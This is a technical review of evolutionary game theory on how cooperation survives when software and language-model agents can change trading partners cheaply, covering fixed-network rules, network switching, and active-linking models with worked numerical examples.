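# Cooperation among AI agents that can change partners at almost no cost

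## Why fixed neighbours protect cooperation, and what software agents can change

In game theory, cooperation means giving something up so that someone else benefits. It has long puzzled biologists and economists, because an individual that accepts help and gives none does better than one that does both. Evolutionary game theory studies this puzzle in whole populations. Individuals play a game with one another repeatedly, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common, either because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others copy them.

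Cooperation can survive when individuals deal with a few lasting neighbours and copy those same neighbours, because cooperators end up next to other cooperators and receive much of the help that cooperators give. Researchers call this well-known mechanism network reciprocity. It fits software agents poorly. These are programs that act for a person or a company, for instance by buying a service. In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the decisions and carries them out, often through other tools. A software agent can replace a trading partner in seconds, so its neighbourhood may not last long enough to protect cooperators.

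### The donation game

In the donation game, two players each decide whether to cooperate. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns the following:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. But two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so the game is a form of prisoner's dilemma.

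In a well-mixed population, every player is equally likely to meet every other. If 60 per cent cooperate, a defector earns 1.8 per meeting on average and a cooperator earns 0.8. If only 10 per cent cooperate, they earn 0.3 and −0.7. The gap is always 1, the cost of cooperating, though it is slightly wider in a small population because a cooperator cannot meet itself. Among 100 players it is about 1.03. Players copy those who earn more, so cooperators dwindle until everyone earns 0 per meeting instead of the 2 they would earn if all cooperated.

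Cooperators here are no more likely than defectors to meet a cooperator, so there is no assortment. Cooperators would do better than defectors only if their chance of meeting a cooperator were higher by more than c/b, which is one third with these numbers.

### What a fixed network supplies

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out when a fixed network favours cooperators. In their model each individual has k neighbours and plays the donation game with all of them. At each step a randomly chosen individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacant place with their own strategy. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to succeed. This "death-birth" process can also describe social learning, in which someone gives up a strategy and copies a neighbour's, with more successful neighbours more likely to be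 copied.

The model also assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs from the game only slightly affect who wins a vacant place. Selection "favours" cooperation if a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, takes over the population more often than it would by luck alone. In a population of 100, the chance by luck alone is 1 in 100. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation when b/c is greater than k.

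With k = 4, as on a square grid, four neighbours compete for the place of an individual that has died. In this example, they include a cooperator and a defector. The dead individual treated both alike, so its contribution cancels out, leaving three other neighbours each. Because strategies spread by copying between neighbours, the cooperator's other neighbours are more likely to be cooperators than the defector's are. If half the whole population cooperates, the cooperator has on average two cooperators among its three other neighbours, and the defector has one. This average difference of one stays the same whatever the overall share of cooperators.

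The cooperator gains b from that extra cooperating neighbour but loses 4c by helping all four neighbours, so its advantage is b − 4c, or b − kc with k neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, the advantage is −1 and defection wins. Raising b to 5 makes it +1. In a ring, where each individual has only two neighbours, b = 3 is enough to give the cooperator the advantage.

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule b/c > k with an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores loops in the network, then checked it against simulations with populations of 100 and 500. At those sizes the rule was necessary but not quite sufficient, and the fit improved as the population grew. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) contains a rigorous proof for large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours.

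Cooperation is harder to sustain on uneven networks. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact formula for the b/c that cooperation requires on any fixed network under weak selection, and applies it to 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. On 29 per cent of them, no benefit was large enough to make selection favour cooperation. On the rest, the required b/c was always above the average number of neighbours. That is a demanding standard for real networks, whose averages range from 2 to 170 in the data collected in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006).

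The protection also rests on conditions, most of which concern neighbours that last:

- The network stays the same from the first cooperator's arrival until one strategy has taken over. Individuals change strategy and never change partners.
- Individuals copy the neighbours they play with. A program that trades with one group and learns from another falls outside the basic model.
- Each individual has few neighbours compared with the size of the population.
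- Selection is weak. The local pattern of who sits beside whom then settles much faster than the overall share of cooperators moves, and the figure of one extra cooperating neighbour describes that settled pattern.

If links move before the pattern settles, the extra neighbour may never appear.

Even on a network that never changes, lasting ties do not guarantee cooperation, because the outcome also depends on how strategies spread. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that if individuals can keep their own strategy when they compare themselves with their neighbours, b/c must exceed k + 2. The threshold is higher because a defector on the edge of a cluster of cooperators does well and so tends to remain a defector. If a successful individual instead reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, an order called "birth-death", selection never favours cooperation. A cooperator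 that helps a neighbour raises the chance that the neighbour's offspring will replace it. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) shows that, for a broad class of networks, the condition for cooperation under birth-death is the same as in a well-mixed population.

Allen and colleagues offer another way to understand the k in the rule. If an individual picks one of its neighbours at random, and that neighbour does the same, the chance that the neighbour picks the individual back is 1 in k. Cooperation does well where this chance is high, which can happen even among individuals with many contacts, provided one tie is much stronger than the others. In a population of 100 where everyone deals with everyone but each individual has one regular partner, their formula shows that b = 3 and c = 1 are enough once the regular tie has about 140 times the weight of any other. The regular partner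 then accounts for about 59 per cent of an individual's dealings and of its copying. A software agent with hundreds of contacts could be in this position if it had one steady supplier, but not if it shopped around afresh each time.

### Counterparty, endpoint and identity

"Changing partners" can mean three things when the partners are programs. For example, an agent might buy translations for a company from a seller that is also an agent. The buyer can change its counterparty by leaving this seller for another. Either side can change its endpoint, the network address that a call goes to, which determines the service or copy of a program that answers. The seller's operator can change its identity by closing the account and opening a new one.

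Current software keeps an agent's identity separate from the address where others reach it. Agents find one another through protocols such as Agent2Agent, in which each agent publishes a card at a fixed path on its web domain, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference lists the agent's name, interfaces and version as separate fields. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains, separates identity from address more fully. In its first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), each agent has a permanent number, and the number's holder can replace the web domain or blockchain address behind it at will. In the deployed version, studied in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the number points to a file of endpoints that the owner can update. The payment wallet is also separate, and the owner can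 transfer the number to somebody else.

These changes affect cooperation differently. A new counterparty changes the network, which is the case most theory covers. A new endpoint leaves the link formally the same, but a different program may be running at the other end. This makes no real difference if the new copy runs the same model with the same instructions, but if it behaves differently, the partner has in effect changed strategy without notifying the buyer.

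An agent that takes a new identity behaves as before but loses its record. This is an identity reset when the operator does it to shed a bad record, and the agent then looks like a newcomer to its old partners. Under ERC-8004, a reset costs only the transaction fees for setting up a new blockchain account. Transferring a registered number can instead give a good record to an owner who never earned it.

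### Two clocks

How long a neighbourhood must last to protect cooperation depends on how quickly agents switch between cooperating and defecting, for whatever reason. Software agents switch at very different speeds.

The quickest change in behaviour happens inside a conversation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes language-model agents bidding against each other in runs of ten rounds. Before the third round, one model worked out the long-term benefit of keeping its bid low and cooperative instead of retaliating against an opponent who had bid slightly higher. A new prompt takes longer, since a person or another program has to write it, but it can change behaviour a lot. In the same experiments, when the prompt named low-bid cooperation as the goal, the agents lowered their bids until they came close to the best joint outcome. The slowest change is a new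 model version from the developer, perhaps every few months.

In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, one individual at a time copies a neighbour's strategy, which is how clusters of cooperators form. A software upgrade can change thousands of agents on the same day, wherever they are in the network. Even if no links change, cooperators are then not especially likely to be next to each other, unless neighbours happen to run the same model.

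Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, assign a typical time Ta to partner change and Ts to strategy change. The time-scale ratio, Ts/Ta, is the average time between strategy changes divided by the average time between partner changes, so a larger value means that partners change faster relative to strategies. Santos and colleagues call this ratio W. Others invert it, counting how many times each individual updates its strategy before the network changes, so small numbers mean a fast-changing network.

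For an agent that takes a new partner once a minute, the ratio of partner changes to strategy changes depends on what counts as a strategy change. If the strategy changes only when the agent's owner rewrites the prompt once a day, the ratio is 1,440. If it changes only with a new model every 90 days, the ratio is about 130,000. But if the agent adjusts its behaviour every ten seconds during a conversation and those adjustments count, the ratio is about 0.17, and partners change more slowly than strategy. An agent that can switch partners in seconds is therefore not necessarily in the fast-partner regime. Which strategy changes count may be a matter of judgement for a language-model agent. The choice matters because the review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) concluded, from models in which partners and strategies both change, that the outcome can depend heavily on the two time scales.

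### Imposed and chosen rewiring

The ratio also leaves out why partners change. Rewiring, which here means any change in who interacts with whom, can happen at times unrelated to who is cooperating. For example, a marketplace assigns the next customer at random, a seller's server goes down, or a program that spreads traffic over several machines sends the next call to a different copy. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) calls such changes exogenous. It found that they help cooperation on some networks, although they would be expected to break up clusters and expose cooperators to defectors.

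Agents can also rewire their own links according to how their partners behave or how they expect them to behave, which is called partner choice. In the model of Santos and colleagues, an individual with a defecting partner tries to move the link to one of that partner's other neighbours. Changing partners in this way can create assortment without a cluster having to survive. Pacheco and colleagues showed that when agents choose their links and the links change much faster than strategies, the population acts like a well-mixed one playing a game with different payoffs.

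In many real cases, partner changes will depend on both outside events and the agent's own choices. The experiment in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) combines them by design. A random draw picks one of an agent's neighbours, or a stranger, and the language-model agent then decides whether to keep, drop or form the link. A defector can also use the freedom to change partners to leave one it has just cheated and look for one that has not met it yet. If partners check records, it can come back under a new name.

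What happens to cooperation when agents change partners faster than they change strategies? And are agents that switch partners this easily better modelled as neighbours on a network or as a well-mixed population with partner choice?

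## Theory: neighbours that change regardless of behaviour

When agents on a fixed network copy their neighbours, cooperators end up surrounded by other cooperators, who help them. Links that change for outside reasons, such as a failed server or a marketplace that assigns customers at random, can separate a cooperator from other cooperators. The effect depends on how the links change. In some models it eliminates cooperation, and in a few it makes cooperation easier than on the same networks held fixed.

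### Partners and sources of learning

An agent need not learn from the agents it trades with. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, separated the two roles. In their model everyone plays the donation game with h partners and copies from g sources, and l of the partners are also sources. Now and then an agent gives up its strategy and takes over that of one of its sources, most likely a successful one. With weak selection and a large population, selection favours cooperation when

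b/c > hg/l

If the partners and the sources are the same k agents, this is the b/c > k rule again. With four partners and four sources, the threshold depends on the overlap as follows:

| Partners who are also sources (l) | Extra cooperating partners a cooperator has | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0 | 0 | no value is enough |

Strategies spread only along copying links, so only agents joined by those links come to resemble each other. Cooperators and defectors are equally likely to have a cooperating partner when they don't also copy from that partner. When they do, a cooperator's chance of having a cooperating partner exceeds a defector's by 1/(g − 1), which is one third when g = 4.

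When a cooperator and a defector compete to pass their strategy to the same agent, full overlap gives the cooperator one more cooperating partner than the defector, as on a fixed network. With l = 2, on average only 1.5 of each competitor's partners, not counting that agent, are also its sources, so the cooperator's lead falls to half a partner. That lead adds 0.5b to its payoff, while cooperating still reduces its payoff by 4c, so it does better than the defector only if b/c exceeds 8.

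The rule gives a threshold that is somewhat too low for small populations. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested it with 15 million simulated runs for each setting. With six partners, six sources and an overlap of two, the rule gives a threshold of 18. In the simulations, the threshold was about 27 in a population of 100 and about 19 in a population of 500. The threshold also rises, to h(g + 2)/l, if agents can keep their own strategy after comparing it with their sources' strategies.

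Suppose each software agent in a population learns from the four agents it trades with. If every agent replaces two of its trading partners but keeps learning from the original four, b/c has to exceed 8 instead of 4 for cooperation to be favoured. If every agent replaces all four, no b/c is high enough. This is only an illustration, because both networks in the model are fixed and each row of the table describes a lasting arrangement.

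Cooperation does much better in the reverse case. In *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026) kept everyone's game partners fixed and let the sources of learning change, always choosing the sources from among the partners. Cooperation did as well as with fixed sources or better, even when the sources changed after only ten updates in the whole population. On a grid where everyone had eight partners, the threshold was 20.44 whether agents learned from all eight, from six or from four. It was well above 8 because the population was small. The hg/l rule also gives a threshold that doesn't depend on the number of sources: if every source is also a partner, l equals g and the threshold is h.

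The threshold was lower because some agents learned from many others and some from few. An agent that learns from few others relies heavily on each of them, and an agent with many links spreads its strategy widely. If two such agents also play the game together, help is more likely to return to the giver.

So changing sources does little harm if the new ones are still partners, but changing partners while keeping the old sources reduces the overlap that cooperators depend on. When Zhao and colleagues let both change together, frequent switching could raise the threshold or make cooperation impossible.

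### Switching between whole networks

Su and colleagues studied agents that copy their current partners. The agents are connected by one of several networks, each linking them in a different way. At each step, every agent plays the donation game with its current neighbours, and one random agent copies a neighbour, with more successful neighbours more likely to be copied. The population then either stays on the same network or switches to another, with probabilities that don't depend on who is cooperating.

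How fast the network changes depends on t, the average number of times each agent updates its strategy before the network switches. If every update counts as a strategy change, t = 1 gives a time-scale ratio of about 1, and t = 0.1 gives a ratio of about 10. The true ratio is somewhat higher because an update can leave the strategy unchanged.

Su and colleagues find the b/c that cooperation requires by tracing copying backwards. Every strategy came from some earlier agent, so the histories of any two agents eventually meet at a common source. The more recent that source, the more likely the two are to share a strategy. Neighbours on a fixed network tend to have a recent common source, but after a switch an agent may face neighbours with whom its common source is much older. Solving for the time back to the common source, for every pair of agents on every network, gives the threshold b/c under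 weak selection for any set of networks and any switching probabilities.

Cooperation is harder when the population jumps between two random networks without communities than when it stays on one. The same holds for jumps between two scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links. Each jump scatters the clusters that cooperators had formed.

Changes in the number of links further hinder cooperation. Su and colleagues generated networks of 100 agents with an average of 20 links each, divided the links between two networks, and had the population alternate between them at t = 1. The threshold was roughly twice as high when almost all the links were in one network as when they were split evenly. Cooperators can form partnerships while there are few links, but defectors break into them when the number of links rises.

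### Communities that trade places

Su and colleagues also found an exception in a population split into two halves joined by a single link. In one half, every agent deals only with a central hub, an arrangement called a star. In the other half, a dense community, everyone deals with everyone. At each switch, the two halves swap structures.

If this network stays fixed and has 17 or more agents, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Selection can even favour spite, which is paying a cost to harm others. But if the halves trade places at t = 1, the b/c threshold approaches 7 as the population grows. Trading places can help cooperation even more in larger structures. In a network of 1,200 agents with four stars, four dense communities and links between all the hubs, b/c must exceed 188.1 if the network is fixed but only 3.49 if the communities trade places.

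The gain arises because cooperation grows faster in the star than it shrinks in the dense half, where defectors exploit cooperators. In a star, the agents around the hub can copy only the hub. If the hub and a few of these agents cooperate, the hub collects help from those few, so the others copy it and cooperation spreads quickly.

On a fixed network the process then stalls. The star fills with cooperators, but cooperation hardly spreads into the dense half, because the agent there that links to the star would be exploited by its many defecting neighbours if it cooperated. Eventually the hub of the star becomes a defector, and defection spreads through the star. Switching prevents the stall. The cooperators in the old star decline slowly once it becomes dense, while the few that survived in the other half can now spread through it because it has become a star.

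Faster switching is better for cooperation here. For large populations split into equal halves, Su and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 16 if each agent updates ten times between switches, 7 if it updates once, and about 6.4 if the network switches ten times per update. The advantage of switching disappears once the number of updates between switches is comparable to the size of the population.

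Every link in a star also exists when that half is dense, so each agent keeps its tie to the hub through every switch. Its other links change, but always within the same group. The benefit survives when the communities are random networks, one sparse and one dense, and when only a small part of the network changes, although it is then weaker. Because the communities keep their members in all these cases, the results do not show that agents that keep replacing their partners would benefit.

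### Recorded contacts and bursts

Models that start from records of real human contact look more favourable to cooperation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, used records of face-to-face meetings at a scientific conference, at a French high school in two different years, and in an office. They cut each record into windows of 1 to 24 hours and made a network from the contacts in each window. Simulated agents played g rounds on each network in turn, and returned to the first after the last. For comparison, other agents played on a single fixed network containing all the contacts.

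The changing networks supported more cooperation than the fixed one over a broad range of g and at almost every temptation to defect. The main game was a mild form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator who meets a defector neither gains nor loses. Harsher versions gave the same general result.

Small values of g were the exception, because clusters had no time to settle before the links changed. In each round every agent may copy a more successful neighbour, so g rounds per network correspond to a time-scale ratio of roughly 1/g. The favourable result therefore applies to populations whose strategies change much faster than their partners. Some of the advantage may come from agents having fewer partners at a time, which also helps cooperation on fixed networks. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about models that change partners and sources together.

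Li and colleagues also measured how much the network changes from one window to the next. Of the links present in either of two successive networks, they took the share present in only one. The measure is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every link is new. Cooperation did best at intermediate values. With very short windows, agents had few partners in each window and most links were gone by the next. With very long windows, the network hardly differed from the fixed one.

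The two studies seem to disagree about burstiness, the tendency of activity to come in short, intense spells. When Li and colleagues shuffled the times and participants of the recorded contacts, which removed the bursts, cooperation rose. Su and colleagues found that a mixture of fast and slow periods of switching lowered the threshold compared with evenly timed switching, typically by about 20 per cent in the most extreme case.

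The findings probably differ because the studies define bursts differently. In the contact records, individuals are busy at different times, so a cooperator's usual partners may be inactive when it is active. In Su and colleagues' model, the whole network goes through quiet periods, during which clusters can grow. Their 20 per cent reduction is also relative to regular switching, which is worse than no switching on networks without communities.

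In *Bursty Switching Dynamics Promotes the Collapse of Network Topologies* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), each link of a fixed network turns on and off independently, after random intervals that are sometimes very long. Agents play with and copy only those neighbours whose links are on, and an agent whose links are all off keeps its strategy. In simulations with 100 agents, the switching lowered the b/c threshold for cooperation, most of all where links were rarely on and agents had many potential neighbours. If links were always on and each agent had eight neighbours, b/c would have to exceed about 9.3 at that population size.

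Zeng and colleagues have no formula for the new threshold, and the average number of active links does not predict it. They also show that switching links off can break a sparse network, with only two neighbours per agent on average, into fragments. Strategies cannot pass between fragments until a link joining them comes back on. In one type of network, the largest fragment held fewer than 8 per cent of the agents.

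In the model of Zeng and colleagues, as in the contact records, old partners come back, which matters a great deal for software. In the model, a link that turns off later reconnects the same two agents, and the contact records repeatedly cover the same few hundred people or fewer.

### From a fixed list to complete reshuffling

Other work studies links that change at speeds closer to those of software. *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 200 agents whose links at any moment are a random selection from a fixed underlying network. One agent updates per round, and the links change every g rounds. The threshold was generally lower when links lasted longer.

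They also ran cases with g = 1 or less, and give electronic communication between intelligent agents as a possible example. With 200 agents, g = 1 means the network changes about 200 times for each update by a given agent. At this speed, they compared types of network. When links were few, networks with highly connected hubs did better than networks in which every agent had the same number of links, but they did worse when links were many. Populations that alternated between the two types did worst at every speed, because successive networks had too little structure in common.

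In at least one case, a fast-changing network can be replaced by its average and analysed with the rules for fixed networks. Li and colleagues recount in the 2026 paper that if a cooperator picks one recipient at random at each step, the outcome under weak selection is the same as on a fixed network where it spreads its help evenly over all possible recipients. They say that finding a good average for networks that change in bursts remains an open problem.

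The random-recipient case suggests that, for software agents, the number of counterparties on an agent's list matters more than the number it uses at once. Suppose a buyer in a population of many thousands deals with one supplier at a time, picked at random from 40 approved ones. On average it has 40 partners. If it learns from some of those 40, the threshold under the hg/l rule is about 40, however few of them it copies. If it dealt steadily with four suppliers instead, the threshold would fall to 4.

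When the list contains everyone, reshuffling is complete, and each agent draws new partners from the whole population before every strategy update. Agents may still copy from a few lasting sources, so clusters of agents with the same strategy can form. Clustering doesn't benefit cooperators, because they help partners drawn from the whole population rather than each other. Payoffs are therefore the same as in a well-mixed population, where defectors earn more than cooperators however large b is.

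Whoever assigns partners has some room to help cooperation through timing when partners are neither fixed nor completely reshuffled. In *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025) derived a condition for cooperation that applies to any sequence of contacts. They found that agents with many links help most if their interactions come late in the sequence. A marketplace that controls who meets whom could in principle use such results, but only if its agents learn the way the models assume.

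### Which conditions software agents meet

That assumption about learning is probably the hardest for software agents to meet. The translation buyer in the previous section is unlikely to copy its strategy from the sellers it deals with. Its behaviour comes from a model developer, its operator's prompt, and perhaps logs of other agents in the same company. Its overlap in the hg/l rule is therefore close to zero, so even permanent counterparties would not protect cooperation. Some partners will behave alike because they run the same model, but that similarity depends on who bought which model and need not follow trading links.

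Returning partners are more plausible. Companies often restrict purchases to approved suppliers, and an agent bound by such a list will meet the same suppliers again, as in the models where links turn off and on. In an open marketplace with thousands of sellers, though, an agent may never meet the same one twice.

Clusters can form during long quiet periods, which require several rounds of copying per partnership. An agent that takes a new partner every minute and gets a new prompt once a day changes its behaviour far too rarely for this. An agent that adjusts its behaviour within each conversation changes often enough, but the models do not describe it because it mostly reacts to its current opponent instead of copying a neighbour that did well.

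Two communities of agents could swap interaction patterns if their work depends on the time of day. One company's agents might deal with a single coordinating program at night and with one another during the day, while the agents of a company in a distant time zone do the opposite. Su and colleagues suggest time zones and shift work as human examples. The benefit to cooperation would carry over only if the agents stayed in their groups and copied the coordinator when it did well.

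Su and colleagues also assume that new strategies appear rarely, and warn that results of this kind need not hold when new strategies appear often. Operators can rewrite an agent's prompt at any time, and each rewrite may put a defector in a cluster of cooperators, or a cooperator among defectors, without any agent copying another.

A marketplace that assigns every job to a random seller comes closest to complete reshuffling, and many services that spread requests over a large pool of sellers would work in much the same way. In these systems, the network does not protect cooperators, however large the benefit of cooperating is.

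## Theory: links chosen much faster than strategies change

Cooperators can do better than under complete reshuffling if agents keep good partners longer than bad ones. Cooperators can then have more cooperating partners than defectors do, even if no neighbourhood lasts long.

Pacheco and colleagues calculated the effect of fast-changing links in a model they call active linking. They found that the result is equivalent to a well-mixed game with different payoffs. Depending on how quickly links form and break, that game can favour cooperators or remain a prisoner's dilemma.

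### From link lifetimes to a new game

Two unlinked agents of types i and j (cooperator or defector) form a link at the rate αiαj, where αi measures how eagerly agents of type i seek links. A link between them breaks at the rate γij, which depends on both types. If γij = 0.8, a link lasts 1/0.8 = 1.25 units of time on average.

Suppose Nij pairs of types i and j are possible and Xij of them currently have a link. The number of links then changes as follows:

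dXij/dt = αiαj(Nij − Xij) − γijXij

The first term counts new links and the second counts lost ones. The two balance when the share of possible links that are present is

φij = αiαj / (αiαj + γij)

This share also equals a link's average lifetime divided by the sum of that lifetime and the average gap before the same two agents link again.

If links reach this balance before anyone changes strategy, an agent of type i is linked at any moment to a share φij of all agents of type j and earns Mij from each. Its total payoff is the same as if it played everyone in the population and received φijMij from each agent of type j, so φijMij is the payoff in the equivalent well-mixed game.

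To update strategies, the model picks two agents at random from the whole population, and one copies the other's strategy. The agent with the higher total payoff is more likely to be copied.

### A worked example

Pacheco and colleagues used b = 1 and c = 0.5, and made cooperators and defectors equally eager to link, with α = 0.4. New links therefore form at a rate of 0.16, and a pair goes an average of 6.25 units of time between links.

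| Agent and partner | Breaking rate γ | Average lifetime | Share present φ | Original payoff | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 0.1 | 10 | 0.615 | 0.5 | 0.308 |
| Cooperator with defector | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.167 | −0.5 | −0.083 |
| Defector with cooperator | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Defector with defector | 0.32 | 3.1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

Defecting always earns a higher payoff in the original game, but in the new one it does so only against defectors. Against cooperators, a cooperator earns 0.308 and a defector 0.167, because the defector quickly loses its cooperating partners. The new game is therefore a coordination game, in which either strategy is the better choice when enough others use it.

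In a population of 100 with 50 cooperators, a cooperator has on average about 30 cooperating and 8 defecting partners, and earns 10.9. A defector has about 8 cooperating and 16 defecting partners, and earns 8.3, so cooperation tends to spread. If only 20 agents cooperate, a cooperator earns −0.8 and a defector 3.3, so cooperation shrinks.

Pacheco and colleagues measure the advantage of cooperators by

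r = (φCC − φCD) / φCC

A defector has only 1 − r times as many cooperating partners as a cooperator. Here r is 0.73, so it has 27 per cent as many. The dilemma becomes a coordination game if r is greater than c/b, a condition with the same form as Hamilton's rule, which describes when it pays an animal to help its relatives. Cooperators then win if their starting share exceeds

(1 − r)c / [r(b − c)]

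With these numbers the formula gives 37 per cent, though Pacheco and colleagues put it at about 35.

So cooperation has to be fairly common before it can spread. *Repeated games and direct reciprocity under active linking* (Pacheco, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) recounts a general rule for large populations under weak selection. Selection favours a single cooperator among defectors only if the tipping point, the share of cooperators above which cooperation spreads, is below one third. The example just misses this condition, which would require r to exceed 0.75. A developer that updates thousands of agents on the same day could push a population across the tipping point in either direction.

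### What nearly free switching does

When cooperators and defectors are equally eager to link, r simplifies to

r = (γCD − γCC) / (α² + γCD)

The numerator is how much faster cooperators' links with defectors break than their links with one another. The α² in the denominator is the rate at which two separated agents link again. Easier switching can raise any of these rates, and the effect on cooperation depends on which ones rise.

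| Change to the example | r | b/c must exceed | Result when b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 1.4 | Cooperators win from a share of 37% |
| Links form and break 100 times faster | 0.73 | 1.4 | Cooperators win from a share of 37% |
| Links only break 100 times faster | 0.87 | 1.1 | Cooperators win from a share of 15% |
| Links only form 100 times faster | 0.04 | 24 | Defectors win |
| Every link also breaks at a rate of 1 for unrelated reasons | 0.36 | 2.8 | Defectors win |
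| Agents cannot tell partners apart | 0 | No value is enough | Defectors win |

Speeding up link formation and breaking by the same factor changes only the time scale, because each link is still present for the same share of the time. Traulsen, Santos and Pacheco (2009) make the same point in *Evolutionary Games in Self-Organizing Populations*. The time scale matters if strategies are changing too.

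Speeding up link formation alone harms cooperation because nearly everyone is then linked to nearly everyone. A cooperator still drops a defector after 1.25 units of time, but the two are linked again after 0.06 units instead of 6.25. They are therefore linked 95 per cent of the time, and the defector earns almost as much as it would if nobody ever left. With b/c = 2, formation can speed up by a factor of only 3.75 before the dilemma returns.

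For software agents, how soon the same two agents deal again therefore matters as much as how quickly they can leave. A buyer might drop a bad seller within seconds and find it at the top of the same directory a moment later. A program that automatically retries failed calls could have the same problem.

Faster breaking alone helps cooperators, but it leaves agents with few links. In the third row of the table, when half of a population of 100 cooperates, a cooperator has on average less than one cooperating partner at a time. Payoffs are then small and chance plays a larger part.

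If switching is almost free, agents will also leave good partners, perhaps for a slightly lower price. This adds the same amount to every breaking rate, so the numerator of r stays the same and the denominator grows. In the example, cooperators can tolerate such breaks at a rate of up to 0.44. At that rate, a link between two cooperators lasts about 1.9 time units instead of 10.

When agents cannot tell partners apart, or can but always switch anyway, all links last equally long and r is zero. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) proved in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* that a population of reinforcement learners that always switch converges on defection.

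These results assume that cooperators and defectors are equally eager for new partners, but defectors lose partners faster and may look harder for new ones. If α is 0.8 for defectors and still 0.4 for cooperators, r falls to 0.54 and cooperators need a starting share of 87 per cent. If α is 1.2 for defectors, the dilemma returns.

Pacheco and colleagues also tried a rule in which a link lasts in proportion to the average profit of the two agents. A link between a cooperator and a defector then lasts half as long as one between two cooperators, and links between defectors don't last at all. By their formula, b/c has to exceed 2 plus the lifetime of a cooperators' link divided by the gap. With the example's lifetime of 10 and gap of 6.25, the threshold is 3.6. Cooperators can do much better by dropping defectors faster.

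### When agents can hold only a few links

In active linking, an agent's number of partners grows with the population. At the example's rates, a cooperator in a population of 10,000 that is half cooperators would have about 3,900 partners at a time. Many software agents probably have far fewer. If an agent in such a population has about ten partners, the time before the same two agents link again must be about a thousand times as long as a link lasts. The α² in the formula is then negligible, and r is close to 1 − γCC/γCD, which is 0.875 in the example.

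In the model of Wu, Zhou and colleagues (*Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, 2010), the total number of links stays constant. In each linking step, a randomly chosen link breaks with a probability that depends on the strategies of the two agents it connects. If it breaks, one of the two, chosen at random, links to a random agent that is not yet its partner.

New partners are random, as in a well-mixed population, but some links last longer than others. The number of links of each type is proportional to how often random pairing produces that type times how long those links last on average. This is equivalent to a well-mixed game in which each payoff is multiplied by the average lifetime of that type of link.

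In the donation game, cooperation can then sustain itself if a link between two cooperators lasts more than b/(b − c) times as long as a link between a cooperator and a defector. It must last more than twice as long if b = 2c, and more than 1.5 times as long if b = 3c. The speed of finding a new partner does not affect this threshold, because in a large population an agent's new partner is rarely the one it just left.

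Switching partners for reasons unrelated to their behavior still harms cooperation. If every link in the example also broke at a rate of 1, links between cooperators would last only 1.6 times as long as links between cooperators and defectors. That is enough to sustain cooperation when b = 3c but not when b = 2c.

So the fall of r to 0.04 mainly endangers agents that can be linked to much of the population at once, such as those in a small closed marketplace. In a large market where each agent has a few partners, easy switching is dangerous mainly if agents also leave cooperators.

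Wu and colleagues also found that cooperators need a smaller starting share if links between defectors break easily. This seems odd, since a defector that leaves another defector is free to find a cooperator to exploit. They attribute the effect to differences between agents that arise when defectors keep switching partners, but the changed payoffs suggest a simpler reason. In their version of the game, defectors earn something from one another, and shorter links reduce those earnings. In the donation game, two defectors earn nothing together, so how long their link lasts makes no difference.

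Their simulations matched the formula well when selection was strong and strategies changed rarely. Under weak selection, cooperation was common just beyond the threshold, where the formula predicts little of it. They attribute this to the limited size of the population and to the formula's use of the overall share of cooperators, which leaves out the influence of the share around each agent.

### How slowly strategies must change

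The derivation assumes that links settle before anyone changes strategy. They settle at the rate αiαj + γij. In the example, the share of links between cooperators and defectors moves about 62 per cent of the way to equilibrium in one unit of time, while the share between cooperators moves about 23 per cent of the way.

Pacheco and colleagues simulated the example with 100 agents at many values of the time-scale ratio Ts/Ta. Every run started with 50 cooperators and every agent linked to every other. At each step, either all agents updated their strategies or the links changed, and the ratio set how often each happened. They did 100 runs for each ratio and counted how many ended with only cooperators.

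Cooperators disappeared at low ratios, as they do when everyone stays linked to everyone, and won at high ratios, as the formula predicts. The outcome switched between ratios of about 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula held even when strategies updated several times as often as the links changed. Traulsen and colleagues found a similar result in a related game, where cooperators almost always won at a ratio of 0.1.

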